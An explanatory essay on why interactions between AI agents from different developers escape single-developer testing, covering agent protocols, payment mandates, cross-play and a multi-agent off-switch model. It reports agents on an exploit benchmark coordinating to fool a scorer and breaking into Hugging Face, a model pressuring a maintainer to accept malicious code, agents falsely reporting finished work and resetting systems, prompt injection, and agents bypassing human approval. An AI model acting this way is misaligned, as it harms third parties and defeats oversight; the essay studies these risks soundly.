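# Interaction effects between AI models from different developers that no single developer can test

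## What is an interaction effect between models, and why does access matter?

Language models from different companies have started to interact directly through software agents that buy, sell, schedule and write code. Some outcomes of these interactions, called interaction effects, would not show up in a test of any one model alone. No single company is well placed to look for them, because none holds all the models.

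Suppose a company wants forty servers and gives the job to an AI agent that runs on one developer's model. The seller also has an agent, which runs on a different developer's model. The two agents negotiate over a few dozen messages, which nobody reads as they are sent, and settle on quantity, price and delivery date. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, uses an invented case much like this one. Current practice is only a little behind. The study reports that agents from the firm Pactum already negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, though the supplier's side is still human.

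Each of these agents combines a model with a scaffold. The model takes in text and produces text, and on its own it cannot send an offer or keep a record of an earlier one. The scaffold is the software around it: the instructions, the tools, the memory, and the code that turns the model's output into an action and feeds the result back as new input. By Reid and colleagues' definition, the combination is an agent because it runs in a loop, planning a step, acting, observing the outcome and repeating. They use "harness" only for the code that runs this loop; in looser usage, "scaffold" covers all the surrounding software. They also caution that words like "plan" and "negotiate" describe a pattern of behaviour and do not imply humanlike thought.

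An agent's developer trained the model it runs on. Its deployer put it to work, often using a rented model. Its principal is whoever it acts for. In the server deal, the buying company is both deployer and principal. But when a shopper uses a start-up's shopping assistant, the start-up is the deployer, the shopper is the principal, and quite possibly neither has any contact with the developer. The agent on the other side of a deal is the counterparty. The buyer usually does not know which model the seller's agent runs on, let alone its instructions.

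### What a developer can do that a customer cannot

A language model is a calculation whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Someone with white-box access can read and change the weights, and can watch the intermediate results while the model runs. Suppose the buyer's agent tends to reveal its spending limit when a seller asks politely. Its developer can record what happens inside the model just before it reveals the limit, and can retrain the model until it stops doing so.

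Black-box access means being able only to send inputs and look at outputs. The hardware buyer has roughly this access as the developer's customer. It can add "never reveal the limit" to the agent's instructions, then ask a few hundred probing questions to see whether the agent keeps the limit secret. If the agent reveals it, the buyer can reword the instruction and try again.

The developer retrains the model with gradient-based shaping. It chooses a score for the behaviour, computes how each weight affects the score, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that improves it. Suppose a toy model has a single weight, *w*, and its opening bid is *w* times the list price. *w* starts at 1.0, and the developer wants bids at 0.8 of list. The error is (*w* − 0.8)², and its slope with respect to *w* is 2(*w* − 0.8), or 0.4 at the start. Each step subtracts a quarter of the slope from *w*,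 so the first step lowers *w* to 0.9. The slope is then 0.2, so the next step takes *w* to 0.85, the one after that to 0.825, and so on towards 0.8.

Training a language model repeats this with billions of weights at once. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates the slopes, and gradient descent takes the steps. Both require access to the weights. Some developers will retrain a model on a customer's examples for a fee, but the developer usually still holds the weights and runs the procedure.

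### The white-box argument

In their essay *AI is easy to control* (2023), the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. A central reason for their optimism is that developers have this kind of access and can read and adjust every weight of an AI, which nobody can do with a human brain.

Belrose (2023) argues in *AI pause will likely backfire* that developers' methods for shaping AI behaviour ought to work, since much weaker methods work tolerably well on people. Getting a complicated system to behave involves observing what it does, choosing a correction, applying it and repeating. The tools for doing this with children and pets are very crude. Brain scans pick up only coarse traces such as blood flow, electrodes reach a tiny fraction of the brain's 86 billion neurons, and nobody has a map of its 100 trillion connections or a way to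 compute which ones to change. Parents therefore rely on example, reward and punishment, and although children sometimes rebel, most people turn out reasonably decent. With artificial networks, developers have "full read-write access to their internals" and can use gradient descent to push the weights towards any criterion they specify.

The boldest step in the argument is Belrose's claim that gradient descent is almost impossible to trick, because everything the model computes enters the calculation. If a model secretly planned to kill its makers, the plan would not improve its score, so training would tend to remove it. The joint essay adds that developers have practical advantages, including full control over an AI's "sensory environment" (everything it takes in) and the ability to reset its memory after each experiment so that it cannot adapt to what the experimenters are doing. Steven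 Byrnes (2023) quotes these passages in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* in order to dispute them.

Byrnes, who is much more pessimistic about AI than Pope and Belrose, accepts the basic facts about access to today's language models but doubts that they settle much. A satisfying explanation of why a model reliably answers "apple" rather than "banana" might take decades, even with access to every weight, whereas the designers of an aeroplane that pitched oddly in thin air could probably explain it fairly soon. This is a fair point about understanding, but it weakens the claim about control less, since gradient descent changes behaviour whether or not anyone understands the result.

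All of this concerns one model with one owner. The "we" who have full access are the people who hold the weights, and the server deal involves two such groups. The buyer's developer can read and adjust the buyer's model but can't access the seller's. It also doesn't control everything its own model reads, because the seller's agent writes half the conversation. Between trials, it can reset its own model but not the seller's agent, which may keep notes on earlier rounds and may be running on a newer model next month.

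In the toy example, the error depended on *w* alone, but the price that two agents agree on depends on both sets of weights, *w*<sub>A</sub> and *w*<sub>B</sub>. Company A can still train *w*<sub>A</sub> if it gets enough practice rounds against the seller's agent to estimate how its own changes affect the price. But it cannot change *w*<sub>B</sub>, so if fixing a bad joint outcome requires a change to *w*<sub>B</sub>, or matched changes to both, Company A cannot fix it, however well it controls *w*<sub>A</sub>.

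The buying company has less access than the developer of the model it rents. It has black-box access to that model and even weaker access to the seller's agent, which it can't test freely because every message it sends is part of a live negotiation. Some developers publish their models' weights, so a buyer that knew the seller's agent ran on such a model could download a copy and study it, but it would still lack the seller's scaffold.

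Byrnes also worries about other people's AI, though for a different reason. He argues that even if an easy technical method of control existed, somebody would fail to use it, out of ambition, bad judgement or curiosity. The server deal can go wrong even if both developers used the method well.

### The gap between separate tests and joint behaviour

Suppose the two agents fill in an order form with a field for the delivery date, and agree on 1 March. The buyer's agent treats that as the day the servers arrive, while the seller's agent treats it as the day they leave the warehouse. In earlier tests of their own agents, the buyer found that its agent never accepts a date too late for the company's needs, and the seller found that its agent never promises a date it can't meet. Both findings were correct, but the servers arrive on 6 March, five days later than the buyer's agent expected.

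Reid and colleagues call the underlying condition semantic divergence: two organisations' agents use the same term with different meanings. They point out that a common form doesn't solve this, because the agents can still disagree about what a field means. If neither deployer defined "delivery", each model used the meaning its training had made more likely. The two models' developers are then partly responsible for the mismatch, though neither knows about the order.

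An interaction effect is a difference between how models behave together and the best prediction anyone could make from tests of each model alone.

An interaction effect isn't necessarily harmful. Two agents might agree on a trade, such as a lower price for later delivery, that suits both principals and that neither developer expected from its tests. Whether something counts as an interaction effect also depends on which tests the developers ran. If the buyer's developer had tested its model against a seller who dates orders by dispatch, the forecast would have included the late servers, and there would have been no gap. Developers can't test every such case in advance, if only because there are too many possible counterparties.

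Many failures between agents are not interaction effects. In Reid and colleagues' hypothetical case, the buyer authorises its agent to spend $20,000, realises partway through the negotiation that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The mistake is hard to undo because another company is now a party to the deal, and the buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process. But testing the buyer's agent alone, with a limit that changes halfway, would have caught this mistake, whereas the problem with the late servers arose only with both agents involved.

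Reid and colleagues argue that agents that each pass their own safety evaluations can still fail as a system, because some behaviour arises only when they interact. In *New Report*, published in February 2025, staff at the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation between AI systems, wrote that AI systems "are developed and tested in isolation", although they would soon be interacting. *New Report* announced a long survey of the resulting risks.

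### Who governs both agents

The options for addressing an interaction effect depend heavily on who has authority over the agents involved. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum set of common rules that binds any two agents when they interact.

The easiest case is singular governance, in which one organisation deploys every agent. If the servers are moving between two divisions of the same company, each with its own agent, the company can inspect both scaffolds, run the agents together in a sandbox before they handle a real order, rewrite their instructions and switch either one off. If the agents use "delivery" to mean different things, someone with authority over both divisions can choose one meaning.

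Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment and accept common rules, as sellers do when they join an online marketplace. Each organisation controls only its own agents. The rules may require members to define their terms, take part in joint tests or follow a set procedure for disputes. Shared technical systems for identity, message formats and logging support these rules. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because an international framework lets them work together.

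In open environments, nobody governs the whole system. The buyer's agent finds a seller on the web, with no marketplace to vouch for it and no agreed rules. Reid and colleagues recommend distrust by default. An organisation can restrict its agent to a narrow range of low-impact actions, or let it deal more freely with agents that follow the same voluntary standards. The second option depends on public registries and reputation systems, which Reid and colleagues describe as largely immature.

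A deployer can move from one setting to another without noticing. Suppose a company builds a customer-service agent, tests it with people, and classifies the system as singular governance because the company runs every agent in it. If a customer then sends their own agent to argue about a refund, the system includes an agent that the company has never seen and does not govern.

These settings classify deployments, mostly without regard to who developed the models. Reid and colleagues treat an organisation and the vendor whose model it uses as jointly deploying one agent. A company that runs its purchasing agent on one developer's model and its warehouse agent on another's therefore counts as a case of singular governance, even if it can't change either model's weights. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a summary of the study by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources,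 says that the available controls "depend entirely" on how much governance the interacting agents share. That seems about right for instructions, permissions and off switches, but it is wrong for gradient-based shaping, because a company with full authority over both agents would still have to ask two developers, quite possibly competitors, to retrain their models.

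## Where do agents from different companies meet, and what has gone wrong there?

Payment firms, cloud platforms and makers of shopping assistants have spent about two years preparing for agents from different companies to interact. By late 2026, many protocols existed for this, but such interactions were still uncommon. Most of the time, an agent still seems to be dealing with an ordinary website or a person.

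### Shops, shared files and a social network

The best figures are for shopping. More than half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to help them choose, but AI agents placed only about one order in 6,150, or 0.016% (Manic, 2026, *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*). Lack of trust is probably part of the reason. 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them (Wahba, 2026, *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*).

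Agents place few orders. Meta's assistant, Muse, placed 53% of them in data from the fraud-prevention firm Forter, reported in The Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026).

In September 2025, OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which let American users buy from Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT. In March 2026, it shifted its focus to helping people find products. OpenAI said the first version "did not offer the level of flexibility" it wanted, TechInformed reported. Forrester attributed the pullback to weak performance, at a time when ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users. Forrester also found that most merchants with apps inside ChatGPT appear to send customers to their own sites to pay. In those cases, a person completes the purchase and no agents interact at checkout.

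Inside companies, agents mostly meet by accident. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026, and found that hardly any had deliberately connected agents across different parts of the business. But agents working for different employees can meet in a shared document, calendar or codebase. Coding tools are an exception, since they routinely start several worker agents on parts of one job. Agents also meet in customer service, where consumers, who don't need a risk committee's approval, have begun to send their own agents to deal with companies' agents.

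One meeting place is Moltbook, a site modelled on Reddit where only AI agents may post. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, reports that it gained 2.6 million registered agents in its first weeks, though not all of them were necessarily active. Moltbook probably brought together models from many developers, because people bring their own agents and popular agent software such as OpenClaw lets the owner pick the model.

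### What the protocols cover

A protocol is an agreed format for messages that sets what they contain, their order and which replies are allowed. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data such as a search engine, a calendar or a company database. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, lets one agent hand work to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) points out that the same program often uses both, accepting a job over A2A and then calling its tools over MCP.

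Under A2A, an agent's owner describes it in an agent card, a small file at a fixed address on the owner's website. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists the required fields: a name, a description, a version number, the addresses where the agent can be reached, its technical capabilities, the formats it reads and writes, and its skills. The owner can add the provider's name, security requirements and digital signatures. None of these fields identifies the model, and neither does any field in the shortened card in Google Cloud's *AgentCard*. If a seller switched its agent to another developer's model, the only sign on the card might be a new version number, if the seller chose to issue one.

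After reading the card, the buyer's agent sends a message, and the seller's agent usually opens a task with an ID number. The task moves through states such as "submitted", "working", "input required" and "completed", and the seller's agent returns any results as files or data. The buyer's agent can see the states and results, but not the other agent's tools, memory, plan or model.

This secrecy is deliberate. An early version of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes a standard for "potentially opaque" agents that can work together without access to each other's internal state. The choice is understandable, because few companies would join a system that made them reveal how their agents work. But it means that two companies whose agents cooperate through A2A can't use it to inspect each other's agents.

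More than 150 organisations back A2A, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google have built it into their agent platforms. Its version 1.0 became final in March 2026, and in August it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also looks after MCP. On the open web, however, Lumar's *A2A agent card* reports that no company could be verified as publishing a public card, although server logs show agents requesting one. specification.website publishes one as a worked example. The public directory of agents that A2A makes possible is therefore nearly empty, at least as far as outsiders can see.

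Payments have several competing or overlapping protocols:

- Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides signed proof that a user authorised a purchase. Google has donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for logging in securely.
- The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* describes as a joint creation of Stripe, OpenAI and Meta, covers more of the shopping trip, from the catalogue and basket to payment and refunds. Any agent can call a checkout that uses it, but merchants decide which agents to accept, according to the Agentic Commerce Protocol website.
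- Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, agents sign their web requests so that a merchant can tell a recognised agent from an unknown bot. Mastercard's Agent Pay issues payment tokens tied to a particular agent.

Alipay has launched a protocol of its own for China.

### One purchase, message by message

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying a pair of gold trainers, women's size 9, for $199. The user approves the purchase in advance and leaves the agent to complete it.

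Besides the shopping agent and the merchant, the purchase involves a credential provider, which supplies the means of payment, such as a digital wallet, and a payment processor, which handles the merchant's side. The user gives consent on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model. The central document is the mandate, a signed statement of what the agent may do. An open mandate sets limits, and a closed mandate approves one particular order.

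1. **The user approves the limits.** The agent drafts two open mandates, one for the goods and one for the payment. In the example, the first allows one pair of these trainers from one named merchant and expires after an hour. The second can set a budget. The trusted surface displays both, confirms the user's identity, perhaps with a fingerprint, and signs them. The mandates include the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them. They have no field for the model behind that key.

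2. **The agent fills a basket.** It talks to the merchant, which may also use an agent, and they settle what to buy and at what price. AP2 leaves this conversation to other protocols. None of AP2's checks covers whether the merchant's claims about the product are true, whether the shopping agent compared the options fairly, or whether one agent manipulated the other.

3. **The merchant signs the order.** The signed order lists the item, the price, and the delivery and return terms. Anyone can now confirm that the merchant offered exactly these terms. The signature doesn't show that the trainers match their description.

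4. **The agent approves the order.** It signs two closed mandates and ties them to the merchant's order with a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a word. In the example this happens 19 seconds after the user's approval. The agent's signature proves that the holder of the authorised key accepted the order, but not that it was a good choice.

5. **The credential provider checks the payment.** It compares the closed payment mandate with the user's limits. If everything fits, it issues a payment token for this purchase, sometimes after consulting the card network.

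6. **The merchant checks the order and takes the money.** Its software confirms that the hash matches the order it signed and that the goods fall within the user's limits. The payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this order. Both then issue signed receipts.

If the merchant or the credential provider can't tell whether the order meets the user's conditions, it can refuse and bring the user back to approve the final order in person.

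AP2 is meant to work with the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which handles browsing and the shopping basket. According to the UCP documentation, when the two are used together, the closed goods mandate must contain the merchant's whole signed offer, so the buyer's signature also covers the seller's.

AP2's formal specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol*, describes the shopping agent as "a potential attacker" and requires all checks to run in ordinary, predictable code, even at a company that uses a language model for everything else. So a confused or hijacked agent can't buy from a shop outside the user's list or change the price after the merchant has signed. The checks should also work whichever model the agent uses, which helps explain why the mandates don't name one.

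But these checks only work for conditions that someone has written into a mandate. If the user sets a limit of $250 and the agent pays $199 when the seller would have taken $150, the order passes every check. The example order also gives its delivery terms as "Standard Shipping" without defining them, so a misunderstanding like the one over the late servers would pass too. The signed records of what each side saw would help in a dispute, but AP2 leaves it to others to settle.

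AP2 has two other gaps. To stop an agent from using one open mandate for several orders, AP2 forbids it to present a second order until it has received a rejection of the first. This relies on the agent to follow the rule, though the design treats the agent as a possible attacker, so a careful credential provider would want to keep its own record. AP2 also doesn't yet cover a shopping agent that passes its mandate to another agent. This excludes purchases made through a chain of agents from several companies, arguably the case where extra checks would help most.

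### Trouble on Moltbook and in a laboratory

Moltbook, a site where agents read each other's posts, is probably the largest public mixture of different developers' models so far. Any post there can carry a prompt injection, which is text planted so that an agent reading it treats it as an instruction. One risk assessment of Moltbook counted 506 attempts in 72 hours. The count alone doesn't show how many agents obeyed or which models they ran on, so it is weak evidence about whether the mixture caused any harm.

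Shapira and colleagues studied a much smaller group more closely. In February 2026 they set up six agents with email accounts, long-term memory and control of their own virtual machines. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks talking to the agents and trying to break them.

They often succeeded. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information, passed unsafe practices to other agents and reported finishing jobs they hadn't finished. In one case, a researcher who didn't own the Kimi agent asked it to keep a secret, then pressed it to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so after asking for confirmation, it reset its whole email setup. It lost access to its mail and didn't properly verify that the secret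 was gone.

One agent and one persistent person were enough to cause that failure. The study used models from two developers, but the four Kimi agents shared one chat server and the two Claude agents shared another, so agents on the same server ran on the same model. People also prompted most of the agents' actions, and the researchers had chosen not to follow OpenClaw's own security advice. Shapira and colleagues explain that they wanted to establish that such failures can happen, not estimate how often they do. Their results can't show whether mixing the two models made anything worse.

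### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious incident of the year involved agents from a single developer, OpenAI. In July 2026, agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings.

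OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. The agents were supposed to work in complete isolation. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its targets can't be broken in the specified way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files.

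The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One began assigning work to others, and in its active periods it sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received assignments that traced back to it. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks because the results would be useful to others. Much of this effort went into fooling an automated scorer that the agents assumed, in their reasoning, would read their records for signs of cheating, but OpenAI's setup never ran that check.

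The agents targeted Hugging Face because they were searching for clues about the scorer. On 10 July one of them found valid login details for the platform that were publicly visible online, and shared them with the others. The next day almost all the agents, about 700, joined the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 already established on the board. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but also wrote that it would help the group's research and that their peers were already involved.

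Nearly all of the agents, and possibly all, ran on OpenAI's models. METR (2026) attributes about 95% of them to an unreleased research model and 5% to the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, but can't rule out a small contribution from other models. So this was an accident among agents that one company owned, ran and could inspect in full. White-box access didn't prevent it, and such access is of limited use without monitoring. According to Anderson's post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring for these tests and was using models that refused hacking tasks less often.

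It is less clear how much of the attack was an interaction effect. An agent working alone could not have run some of the experiments, but the investigators found it hard to say how much the cooperation helped overall, and the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer. Anderson says that agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Testing one agent on an impossible task might have revealed that tendency, but not the attack by 700 agents that grew out of it.

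The details also warrant caution because the transcripts were so long that METR had to leave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. These agents made mistakes, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the agents had misled them.

### Has there been a serious accident between developers?

Two other prominent incidents also involved models from a single developer, Anthropic. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had exceeded its limits during a cybersecurity test by pressuring the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. Copies of the model in separate test runs also coordinated through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. In the earlier incident, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a hacking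 group known as GTG-1002 ran an espionage campaign using a team of Claude agents that people had set up to work together.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a serious accident caused by models from different developers interacting. This is only mildly reassuring, for two reasons.

The obvious explanation for the lack of serious damage in shops is that two companies' agents have had few chances to cause it. If agents place one order in 6,150, and an ordinary website rather than another agent handles many of those, they seldom deal with each other.

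The other is that such accidents would be harder to see. The Hugging Face investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the message board, all from one company that had agreed to help. If the agents had belonged to two companies, each would have held part of the record, and an investigator would have needed both to cooperate. Smaller failures, such as an overpriced order or a late delivery, might not prompt an investigation, because they look like ordinary business mistakes and neither company has much reason to ask whether the two models caused them together.

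Agents from a single developer may also be unusually prone to joining forces. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training its agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more willing to defer to others. If each developer's agents learn to defer only to agents like themselves, agents from other developers may be harder to recruit. But Anthropic probably trains its models similarly, and the habit could carry over to any agent that assigns work confidently enough. None of these incidents tested that, because nearly every agent involved was dealing with copies of itself or a closely related model.

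## Why can a developer not find these effects by testing its own model?

A developer can find some of these effects by testing. In the server deal, the developer of the buyer's model can rent a rival's model, as any customer can, give it a seller's instructions and have the two negotiate a thousand times. This kind of test, which pairs agents built or trained separately, is called cross-play, and it requires only black-box access to the rival's model. If the two models tend to interpret "delivery" differently, the developer would probably notice within a few dozen orders.

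A developer with a large enough testing budget could find some of the effects that cross-play misses, but it could find the rest only with help from the rival or its customers.

### What a rented rival leaves out

A tester that rents a model doesn't get the seller's scaffold with it. The seller's deployer has good reason to keep the scaffold private, since its instructions may include the lowest price the deployer will accept. The tester therefore has to invent a seller. If it wants to copy a particular seller, it may not know which model to rent, because an A2A agent card doesn't name the model.

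A developer also can't get access to a model that its rival hasn't released. Such models can still affect outsiders. An unreleased model powered about 95% of the agents behind the attack on Hugging Face. Released models can change after a developer has tested them. In the May 2025 version of its business terms, OpenAI reserves the right to update its services and promises a warning only if an update materially reduces their functionality. It presumably wouldn't have to warn anyone about an update that made a model negotiate more stubbornly.

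A developer also can't look inside a rival's model. Suppose it tests its buyer model against a seller model rented from a rival, and in one negotiation out of 500, the seller agrees to an absurdly low price. The buyer's developer can read the messages and inspect its own model, but it can't tell whether the seller misread a number or is generally susceptible to certain phrases, so it can't predict where else the problem will appear.

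More money would buy longer tests and bigger groups of agents. It wouldn't buy the seller's scaffold, the unreleased model or the internals.

### What the terms of service allow

OpenAI forbids business customers to reverse engineer its services, try to extract its models, or use their output to develop competing AI models. It makes two exceptions, for fine-tuning OpenAI's own models and for building tools that sort or classify data, provided customers keep those tools in-house. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024) also ban reverse engineering, along with using the service to build a competing product or train a competing model without approval. Anthropic has since replaced that version, but ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, recorded nearly the same clause in May 2026. Both companies also limit use to the countries they support, so a developer based elsewhere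 can't buy access under these terms.

None of this mentions cross-play. The one public dispute suggests that rivals tolerate some testing of their models. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, writing and safety-related prompts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. OpenAI called this industry-standard benchmarking and safety work (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*). Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

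A developer can probably run cross-play against a rival's model, though this depends on the rival's goodwill. Acting on the results is harder. If the tests reveal a bad interaction, the obvious fix is to train on the transcripts, but half of every transcript is the rival's output. On a plain reading, OpenAI's terms forbid a competitor from training on such transcripts. The competitor could use them to build an in-house detector for bad negotiations, or train its model against one with public weights if the licence permits. Neither option lets it train against the rival model its customers will encounter.

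### One loss, two owners

Suppose the rival gives permission. Let θ<sub>A</sub> be the weights of the buyer's model, θ<sub>B</sub> the weights of the seller's model, and L(θ<sub>A</sub>, θ<sub>B</sub>) the average loss when the two models negotiate, where a higher loss means a worse joint outcome.

Developer A can estimate how its own weights affect this loss without ever seeing θ<sub>B</sub>. The probability of a whole conversation is the product of the probabilities of its messages, so the logarithm of that probability is a sum, with one part for A's messages and one for B's. A's weights don't appear in B's part, which therefore drops out when A computes the slope:

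slope of L with respect to θ<sub>A</sub> = average of (loss of the conversation × slope of the log-probability of A's own messages)

In practice, A plays many negotiations, scores each one, and adjusts its weights to make the messages it sent in low-scoring ones less likely. It needs B's replies for this but not B's weights. Gradient-based shaping therefore still works when B is another developer's model, which is a point in favour of Pope and Belrose's optimism.

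But it shapes only one side. To compute the slope with respect to θ<sub>B</sub>, A would need the log-probabilities of B's messages and how they depend on B's weights. Paying B's developer for a fine-tuned copy wouldn't help either, because the seller's agent would still run on the original.

B's owner may also retrain in response to what A does. Suppose the buyer opens at *w*<sub>A</sub> times the list price, the seller opens at *w*<sub>B</sub> times the list price, and the share of negotiations that collapse is L = (*w*<sub>B</sub> − *w*<sub>A</sub>)². With *w*<sub>A</sub> = 0.8 and *w*<sub>B</sub> = 1.0, 4% of negotiations collapse. The slope with respect to *w*<sub>A</sub> is −0.4, so A correctly learns from cross-play that a higher opening bid would save deals. A raises *w*<sub>A</sub> to 0.9, tests again, finds that only 1% collapse, and releases the new model.

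The seller's developer then notices that buyers have become more generous, and retrains its model to open at 1.1. The gap is 0.2 again, 4% of negotiations collapse again, and if the two sides usually split the difference, the buyer now pays 10% of list price more than at the start. A's tests were accurate on the day it ran them. The full effect of its change was

∂L/∂*w*<sub>A</sub> + ∂L/∂*w*<sub>B</sub> × (change in *w*<sub>B</sub> per unit change in *w*<sub>A</sub>) = −0.4 + 0.4 × 1 = 0

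and cross-play against a fixed rival measures only the first term. The last factor depends on decisions that people at another company haven't made yet. A could try to learn it by watching how the rival responds to each release, but a handful of releases a year is very little data, and the rival has other reasons to retrain.

Opponent shaping refers to methods for steering how another agent learns. In the essay *Why multi-agent safety is important*, Akbir objects that these methods worked only if the user knew the opponent's parameters or how it learned. A developer normally doesn't know either of these things about a competitor's model.

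### Counting the combinations

Suppose the market contains 20 models and deployers run each one in any of five common scaffolds, which makes 100 configurations. Agents with the same configuration can interact, so there are 100 × 101 / 2 = 5,050 different pairs and (100 × 101 × 102 × 103) / 24 = 4,421,275 different groups of four.

A developer with one of the 20 models needs to test only the groups that include it, but there are still 490 such pairs and 808,995 such groups of four. If a failure occurs in 1% of runs, about 300 runs are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, because 0.99<sup>300</sup> is about 0.05. At an assumed price of one dollar a run, testing the pairs would cost $147,000, which a large developer could easily afford. Testing the groups of four would cost about $243 million.

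Each time a rival replaces one model, the developer also has to repeat its tests of 25 pairs and 116,450 groups of four. It can feasibly retest the pairs, but not the larger groups.

These figures are too low because they leave out the deployers' instructions, which vary without limit, but they also overstate the testing needed by counting every configuration as a separate case. If most of the 20 models respond to an ambiguous delivery date in the same two or three ways, a much smaller set of tests would be enough.

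### Do safe agents make a safe group?

Groups of agents need to be tested because a group's safety often doesn't follow from the safety of its members, even when one organisation controls every agent. Anderson points out that a group can lack a safety property that all its members have, and can also have a dangerous ability that none of them has. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, for example, the hackers split the work into pieces that each looked harmless to Anthropic's monitoring.

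The clearest demonstration is a mathematical one, in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026), which studies corrigibility, meaning an agent's willingness to let people oversee it and switch it off. It builds on a 2017 model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which a single agent can act, ask a human first, or switch itself off. The human knows whether the action would do good and can block it if it wouldn't, so an agent that is unsure gains by asking. But if the human sometimes makes mistakes, an agent that is confident enough does better by acting without asking.

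Agrawal and colleagues calculate how confident the agent must be to decide without asking the human. If the agent's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how error-prone the human is, the agent asks as long as μ lies between −σ²/2β and σ²/2β. When σ and β are both 1, this range is −0.5 to 0.5.

The example has two agents that each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager who oversees both. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. If the other agent were switched off, each agent would ask the manager, because 0.48 is below 0.5. But if both campaigns run, they share a budget, and their combined value is 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. The table gives the values that agent 1 and agent 2 expect, in that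 order.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| **Agent 1 asks** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If both agents ask, agent 1 expects 0.39. It would get 0.41 by launching instead, because asking allows the manager to run only the other campaign, which agent 1 rates as a loss. Once agent 1 launches, agent 2 expects 0.03 from asking and 0.10 from launching, so it launches too. Neither agent can then do better by changing only its own choice. Both launching is the only stable outcome in which each agent settles on a single option, and both expect less from it than if they had both asked.

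This happens because each agent has become more certain about the effect of its own choice. If agent 2 launches, adding campaign 1 changes the total by 0.4 times the difference between the two campaigns' values. Agent 1 expects this change to be worth 0.384, with a variance of 0.32. That expected value is well above the limit for asking, which is now 0.32/2 = 0.16.

Corrigibility carries over to groups of any size when the values of the agents' actions add up, because the other agents' contributions then cancel out of each agent's comparison. Small departures from addition can break this. If running both campaigns added a fixed bonus of 0.15, an agent that valued its own campaign at 0.4 would compare 0.55 with the limit of 0.5, and would stop asking once it expected the other agent to launch. Agrawal and colleagues report similar failures under several other ways of combining values, and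 call such failures the norm.

The model makes strong assumptions, namely that there is one human overseer, the agents choose at the same moment without communicating, and their beliefs are fixed and known to each other. Language models don't work through payoff tables like this, and the paper includes no experiments with them. The single-agent result is also fragile, so not all of the fragility comes from adding a second agent. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* argues that the single-agent result can fail if the game repeats, the human is irrational or asking carries a penalty.

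Agrawal and colleagues leave systems with separate owners, the case that matters most here, for future work, though they expect separate ownership to make things harder. An earlier version of their paper gives an informal example in which two countries' cyber-defence systems face the same threat. If both wait for human approval, each side gets a payoff of 6, and if both act without waiting, each gets 3. A system that waits while the other acts gets only 2. Agrawal and colleagues therefore find two stable outcomes, both waiting or both acting, and which one occurs depends on what each system expects of the other. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, study a defending agent that faces an adversary. They derive what the defender must believe about the game and about human rationality to keep deferring to people.

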